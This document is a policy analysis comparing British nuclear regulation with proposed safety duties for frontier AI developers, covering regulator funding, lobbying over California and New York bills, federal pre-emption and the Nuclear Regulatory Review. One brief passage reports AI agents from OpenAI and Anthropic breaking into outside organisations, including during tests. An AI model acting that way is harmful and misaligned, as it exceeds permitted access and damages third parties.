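Regulators have far less money than the companies they would be fighting. ONR has roughly 700 staff and an income of around £100 million a year. A developer with annual revenue of $65 billion takes in that much in less than a day.

| Body | Approximate staff | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| ONR | 700 in total | Almost entirely the companies it regulates |
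| Ofcom | 450 for online safety | Regulated companies, through fees based on revenue |
| European AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, not all on frontier models | EU budget |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | British taxpayers |

Ofcom's figure comes from evidence to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that these people had spent about a year and a half writing codes before enforcement could begin. The AI Security Institute's experts would help a prosecution only if the Institute lent them to a regulator.

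How the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) charges may matter as much as the amount. It recovers the cost of its work from licensees, so a company that prolongs an argument over a safety case also pays for the inspectors' extra time. In the delay model, this raises the cost of resisting. Ofcom's fees depend on a company's revenue, so they do not rise when a company resists. ONR's system may change, because it began a review of its funding after the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025.

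Companies can also go to court over the fees that fund their supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission charges the largest platforms for supervising them. Meta and TikTok won their case over these fees in September 2025 because the Commission had set out the formula for calculating them in the wrong kind of legal instrument. The court kept the fees in place for up to a year while the Commission corrected the mistake. Parliament could make an AI regulator's income safer by putting the formula in the statute. The EU's AI Act doesn't impose a comparable fee on developers.

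Even a well-funded regulator cannot acquire expertise immediately. ONR reports a skills shortage across the nuclear sector, and AI specialists are even harder for a public body to recruit, because developers can pay them several times as much. If a developer hires an inspector who has worked on its case, the regulator loses somebody who understands the evidence, and the developer gains their knowledge of how the regulator thinks, even if they never reveal a confidential document. Staff who hope for a job with a developer may also be reluctant to upset one.

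The evidence for that last worry is mixed. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2015 and found that those who later left for private law firms had, on the whole, obtained tougher results, perhaps because ambitious lawyers want to show future employers how good they are. People also move from industry to regulators. Cheshire used to work at BT and Channel 4, both of which Ofcom regulates. A ban on joining a developer for a year or two would protect open cases, but it would make recruitment harder unless the regulator paid people for accepting it.

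### Why a developer might comply anyway

The delay model leaves out most of the reasons a company might have for cooperating. A developer that wants to go public has to tell investors about serious legal disputes and risks. An unresolved order against its main product could lower its share price or delay the listing, and either might cost far more than a fine. After the listing, shareholders could sue if the company had played down the problem. Some investors would still prefer a company that defended its revenue, so a planned listing gives the developer more reason to settle quickly than to accept every demand.

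Business customers also put pressure on a developer facing an enforcement case. A bank that has built a model into its systems needs to know the model will still be available next year, and its own regulators may ask why it relies on a supplier accused of inadequate safeguards. The bank can demand assurances in its contract or move to a competitor. Ordinary users are less likely to notice the case, so this pressure would be weaker for a company that mainly sells subscriptions to the public.

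Insurers could add to the pressure. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording that lets them exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. A developer or its customers may have to show an insurer good safeguards to get that cover back, and an open dispute with a safety regulator could make that harder. The largest developers can cover many losses themselves, so insurance probably has more influence on their customers than on them.

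The break-ins of 2026 have also made resistance harder to defend in public. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, neither company could easily dismiss the danger as hypothetical. A developer that went to court to avoid securing its test environments would risk a harsher jury verdict after the next incident, because the regulator's warning would be part of the evidence.

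If a regulator orders only one developer to add a filter that customers dislike, the developer has a strong reason to fight the order, because those customers may switch to a competitor. The regulator could reduce this resistance by requiring every developer to add the filter by the same date, since each would then lose less by complying. This would not work for a fault in one company's model.

A company can also obey an order while disputing the fine, as BA did when it improved its security during its long argument with the ICO. A safety regulator can tolerate this because its main concern is reducing the danger. If its staff and money are limited, it should put them into defending the order and be more willing to compromise on the fine. But it cannot compromise every time, because companies would soon learn to treat a proposed fine as the start of a negotiation.

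## Lobbying over the duty and the regulator

To avoid fighting an adequacy duty in court, developers can lobby legislators to leave it out of a law or ask a higher level of government to override the law. If the duty survives, they can still lobby over the regulator's guidance, leadership and budget. Developers are entitled to do all of this, and they are sometimes right that a duty is badly designed.

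### How the American duties lost their standard of care

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that contained an adequacy duty for developers of AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Early versions would have required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage, and would have created a state agency to oversee the developers.

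Anthropic asked for major changes that July. It wanted the state to hold developers responsible mainly for harm that had already happened, and it opposed the new agency. In August, Wiener dropped the agency, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", and limited most civil penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

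OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate these risks, and Meta and Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. He did not object that "reasonable care" was too vague.

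The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, contained a similar duty. It prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Technology trade groups lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if legislators replaced most of the text with provisions close to California's SB 53.

| Clause | SB 1047 as passed | RAISE Act as first passed | State laws after the changes |
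|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for safeguards | "Reasonable care" to prevent critical harm | "Appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk | Company sets its own in a published framework |
| Ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Means of shutting the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | No | Illinois only, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | Usually 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York |
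| Maximum first penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training | $10 million | $1 million |

Lawmakers kept the requirements for written plans and incident reports but dropped the duty to be reasonably safe. Victims may still be able to sue a careless developer for negligence, because these laws do not abolish the ordinary duty of care. But a negligence claim normally requires that somebody has already been hurt.

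Both lobbying and expert advice shaped SB 53. After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report emphasised transparency and independent checks. Wiener based SB 53 largely on that report. An earlier draft would also have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

Lobbying came close to removing the duty in Europe too. The French developer Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha argued against binding rules, and in November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for general-purpose models. The European Parliament resisted, and the binding duty to mitigate systemic risks stayed in Article 55.

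### Federal attempts to override the states

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that part in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, tried to add it to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again.

President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025. The order created the Justice Department task force that later joined xAI's suit against Colorado. Trump also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat may deter states that depend on the funding from passing such AI laws.

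In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that imposed undue burdens. It proposed that states not regulate AI development and that Congress not create a new federal body to write AI rules. Together, these proposals would leave no state adequacy duty for frontier models and no specialist federal regulator to enforce a national one. None of these efforts had displaced the California, New York or Illinois laws by December 2026.

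Companies have a fair argument for a single national rule, since 50 different definitions of "reasonable" would be expensive to follow and might conflict. But a national rule does not have to be weak. The EU's AI Act largely prevents member states from adding their own requirements for general-purpose models, but it imposes the duties in Article 55 instead.

### Political spending on both sides

AI companies and investors have also spent heavily on elections, where they can influence who writes the laws.

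| Donor or group | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million raised in 2025, by its own account | Supports candidates who favour light national rules over state laws |
| Meta | About $65 million for its own state-level committees | Supports state candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Anthropic | $20 million to Public First Action, February 2026 | Supports candidates who favour AI safeguards |

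Most of the money that Leading the Future disclosed in its federal filings for 2025 came from Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main fundraising committee supporting Trump. The Brockmans gave as individuals, so their donations are not proof of OpenAI's own policy. These figures predate most of the 2026 election campaign, so they understate what each side eventually spent.

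Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Its advertisements attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company that had contracts with immigration authorities, rather than his views on AI. Other legislators could see that sponsoring an AI safety bill might bring an expensive campaign against them.

Companies spend much less on lobbying officials directly. In federal disclosures for 2025, Meta reported about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. These reports do not separate lobbying on safety duties from lobbying on chips, copyright or tax.

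### What developers say they would accept

Some developers have supported regulation. xAI's Elon Musk publicly supported SB 1047 even though it imposed a duty of reasonable care, and Anthropic eventually gave it cautious support. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed New York's amended law. In 2026, some developers backed Californian bills on independent auditing. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules.

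Most of this support is for lighter duties than SB 1047's, such as following a published plan or letting an auditor check that the company has done so. OpenAI's call for "mandatory" rules leaves open what the rules would require. A company could support a compulsory national testing scheme and still oppose any duty to make its models adequately safe.

OpenAI's record gives some reason for doubt. In 2025, it asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with the federal government. In 2026, it backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which Anthropic opposed. The bill would have protected developers from liability for some catastrophic harms if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer could therefore have been careless without being liable, which is nearly the opposite of an adequacy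 duty.

Developers may also change their minds as they learn more about the risks. OpenAI made its September call after its own agents broke into Hugging Face. It would be unfair to dismiss the call just because the company opposed a stronger state law two years earlier. A better test will be whether OpenAI supports a bill that lets a regulator stop a release the company thinks is safe.

### The case against vague duties

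One good argument against adequacy duties that does not depend on a company's profits is that they allow arbitrary enforcement. An official who can choose among several defensible meanings of "unreasonable risk" can be strict with a company that criticises the government and lenient with one that supports it. This is a bigger worry where politicians appoint the enforcer or the enforcer is elected, as California's Attorney General is.

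Large companies can bear the uncertainty of a vague duty more easily than small ones. OpenAI can pay lawyers and engineers to work out what a regulator is likely to accept, and can survive a wrong guess. A start-up may have to choose between copying a bigger company's expensive safeguards and abandoning the product. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, raised a similar concern about the first RAISE Act, arguing that large fines for minor breaches could threaten smaller companies.

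Thresholds partly address this objection, because SB 1047 applied only to very expensive models and SB 53's main duties apply only to large developers. But a threshold does not help a company that has just crossed it, or a smaller company whose large customers demand the same safeguards.

The nuclear industry provides some evidence of both the cost and the unequal burden. According to Fingleton, some companies new to Britain worry that arguing with regulators will damage their reputation, so they add precautions they think are unnecessary. An established company with experienced staff can more easily defend a cheaper design. AWE defended a cheaper design for earthquake protection at a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months.

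### What the Nuclear Regulatory Review found

In the Nuclear Regulatory Review, Fingleton argues that regulators and companies have applied ALARP too cautiously, at great expense and with little benefit. One of his main examples is a benchmark for the radiation dose that a nuclear site gives to people outside it. ONR set this at 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year, based on a one-in-a-million annual risk of death and an assumed 5% risk of death for each sievert (1,000 mSv):

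0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 mSv

People in Britain receive about 2.7 mSv of radiation a year on average, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. ONR intended inspectors to spend no more time on a risk once it was below the benchmark, but Fingleton found that companies and inspectors treated the benchmark as a target. In 2006, ONR's predecessor lowered several such benchmarks because typical doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimate of the danger had hardly changed.

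Relevant good practice can become stricter in the same way. If one power station installs a better system, inspectors may expect it at the next one, even if the risk there does not justify it. When Hitachi-GE sought approval for a reactor design in Britain, some inspectors challenged the position of its spent fuel pool by citing a rule from Sizewell B, a different type of reactor. One suggested alternative needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design, but by then the company had spent a lot of time and money on the argument.

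Fingleton blames companies as well as ONR. He criticises companies for treating guidance for inspectors as a list of requirements, and for adopting expensive solutions without asking whether a cheaper one would do. Much of the nuclear industry also faces little competition, so it has a weak financial incentive to resist unnecessary precautions. Frontier AI developers compete much harder, so they would probably be less willing to accept such precautions.

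He proposed two changes to the ALARP test. Ministers would direct ONR to treat risks below a "broadly acceptable" level as ALARP unless there were strong reasons not to. They would also replace "grossly disproportionate" with a more balanced proportionality test that took into account whether a safety measure might prevent a "desirable activity". Under the second change, an AI developer could argue that a safeguard was unnecessary partly because it would delay a useful model.

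The legal argument for changing the test is reasonable. In *Baker*, a case about noise in knitting factories, Lord Mance called gross disproportion an "unjustified gloss" on the statute, which refers only to what is reasonably practicable. Fingleton reports that lawyers disagree about whether that remark is binding. The traditional reading from *Edwards* is therefore less secure than it appears in ONR's guidance.

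Outside interests contributed to the review, as they do to most consultations. Nail (2025) reports in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* that the proposed proportionality test is "substantively identical" to one that his law firm, Burges Salmon, submitted. The firm published its submission, so anyone can assess the argument. The World Nuclear Association (2025), an industry body, also contributed and welcomed the result. But the review does not cite individual submissions or the evidence behind its case studies, partly to encourage people to speak openly. Readers therefore cannot easily check whether ONR had better reasons for its demands than the companies recalled.

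### What the government accepted

Ministers accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations but softened some of the most important ones. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law, rather than abolish the test, and to maintain the current level of protection. It chose to ask an expert panel what "broadly acceptable" should mean instead of immediately directing ONR to accept low risks, and kept the option of going further if the panel's work did not have the intended effect. It did not change the legal dose limits.

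The UK government also plans to give ONR a statutory objective to further economic growth, climate and national security goals. This would give inspectors a legal reason to consider the drawbacks of delay as well as the danger. A similar objective would matter for an AI regulator because almost any restriction on a leading model could slow growth or weaken a country's position against its rivals.

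Some of these changes need legislation. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) notes that the government announced a bill in May 2026 but gave few details. It warns that a new proportionality test could affect every high-hazard industry under the Health and Safety at Work Act, so a campaign about nuclear costs could also change the law for chemical plants and oil rigs.

*Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports an assessment by the think tank Centre for British Progress that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had progressed significantly by the end of September. The government's new definitions of acceptable risk were more than 90 days late.

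### How guidance, money and appointments change enforcement

Without waiting for a new law, ONR's chair and chief executive promise in its *Corporate Plan 2026/27* (2026) that the regulator will be "less risk-averse and more open to innovation", while keeping safety and security "paramount". They also promise simpler guidance and fewer administrative burdens.

ONR (2026) followed this in July with a draft of new safety assessment principles, the main guidance its inspectors use to judge safety cases.

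| Annual dose in normal operation | Old benchmark | Proposed benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Person outside the site | 0.02 mSv | 0.1 mSv |
| Employee who does not work with radiation | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv |

By the same calculation as before, 0.1 mSv corresponds to an annual risk of death of about five in a million. The dose is a tenth of the legal limit for the public and far below the average natural dose. The draft may well be a sensible correction. But under it, inspectors would not seek further improvements once a site meets the benchmark, although the law still requires the company to reduce exposure so far as is reasonably practicable. A company could therefore break its legal duty by leaving out a cheap improvement, and ONR would normally not pursue the breach.

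Guidance for an AI regulator could have the same effect. If inspectors were told to stop asking questions once a model had passed a standard test, developers would get most of the benefits of a legal exemption without a vote in Parliament, and they would have a strong reason to lobby over the test. ONR at least published its old and new figures together and invited comments, so opponents could see what it proposed to relax.

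Ministers can also put pressure on a regulator through its funding. The UK government accepts that ONR needs to pay specialists better, but has made better pay conditional on "substantial cultural change". It has attached a similar condition to reforms that would give ONR more control over its income. ONR's budget for 2026/27 is £110.8 million, only £0.1 million more than the year before, which is a cut after inflation. ONR lists a perceived loss of independence among the risks it has to manage.

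The government has a legitimate reason for these conditions, since higher pay alone would not fix poor decisions. But an inspector who knows that better pay depends on the regulator becoming less cautious has a reason to approve a doubtful case. An AI regulator would face more of this pressure if it had to negotiate its budget each year with a department responsible for attracting AI investment.

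Appointments can change how a regulator behaves faster than guidance or budgets can. In January 2025, British ministers pushed out the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority because they wanted more emphasis on growth, and temporarily replaced him with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK. The authority's statutory duties stayed the same. In June 2025, Trump dismissed a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which was designed to be independent of the president.

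### Telling lobbying from fair criticism

The American nuclear regulator has since proposed to remove its adequacy duty. The duty, known as ALARA, requires companies to keep radiation exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable", even if they already meet the legal dose limits. CAI's *Longtime radiation safety rule 'ALARA' on the chopping block* (2026) reports that the commission wants to rely on the limits alone, following an executive order from Trump. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said this would raise "the standard for regulatory clarity" without lowering the standard for safety.

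The new rule would be clearer, because an inspector could check a dose reading against a number. But it would also demand less, since a company below the limit could stop looking for cheap ways to reduce exposure. Workers could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if their five-year average stayed below it. Holtec, which owns a closed nuclear plant in Massachusetts, says ALARA (keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable") burdens the industry without improving health. Local campaigners reply that the limits do not protect the most vulnerable people. This is partly a scientific disagreement about low doses, so the companies' financial interest does not prove that they are wrong.

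Industries also object to precise rules, so vagueness is not always their real objection. Britain has a pass-or-fail test for how many people may live near a new reactor. It divides the surrounding area into twelve slices and a series of rings, gives more weight to people who live closer, and compares the results with fixed limits. Reactor developers can tell whether a site passes, but Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026) criticises the test's scientific basis and reports that the nuclear industry prefers the flexible factors used for other aspects of choosing a site. Those factors are much closer to an adequacy duty.

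Criticism of a vague duty can be judged partly by what the critic would replace it with. Hochul complained that the first RAISE Act was not specific enough. Legislators could have kept the ban on unreasonably risky releases and listed the tests a developer must run and the harms it must prevent. Instead they removed the ban, which removed the vagueness but also most of the protection. Fingleton's complaint about the 230-metre ramp is easier to accept because it concerns a particular demand that ONR eventually dropped.
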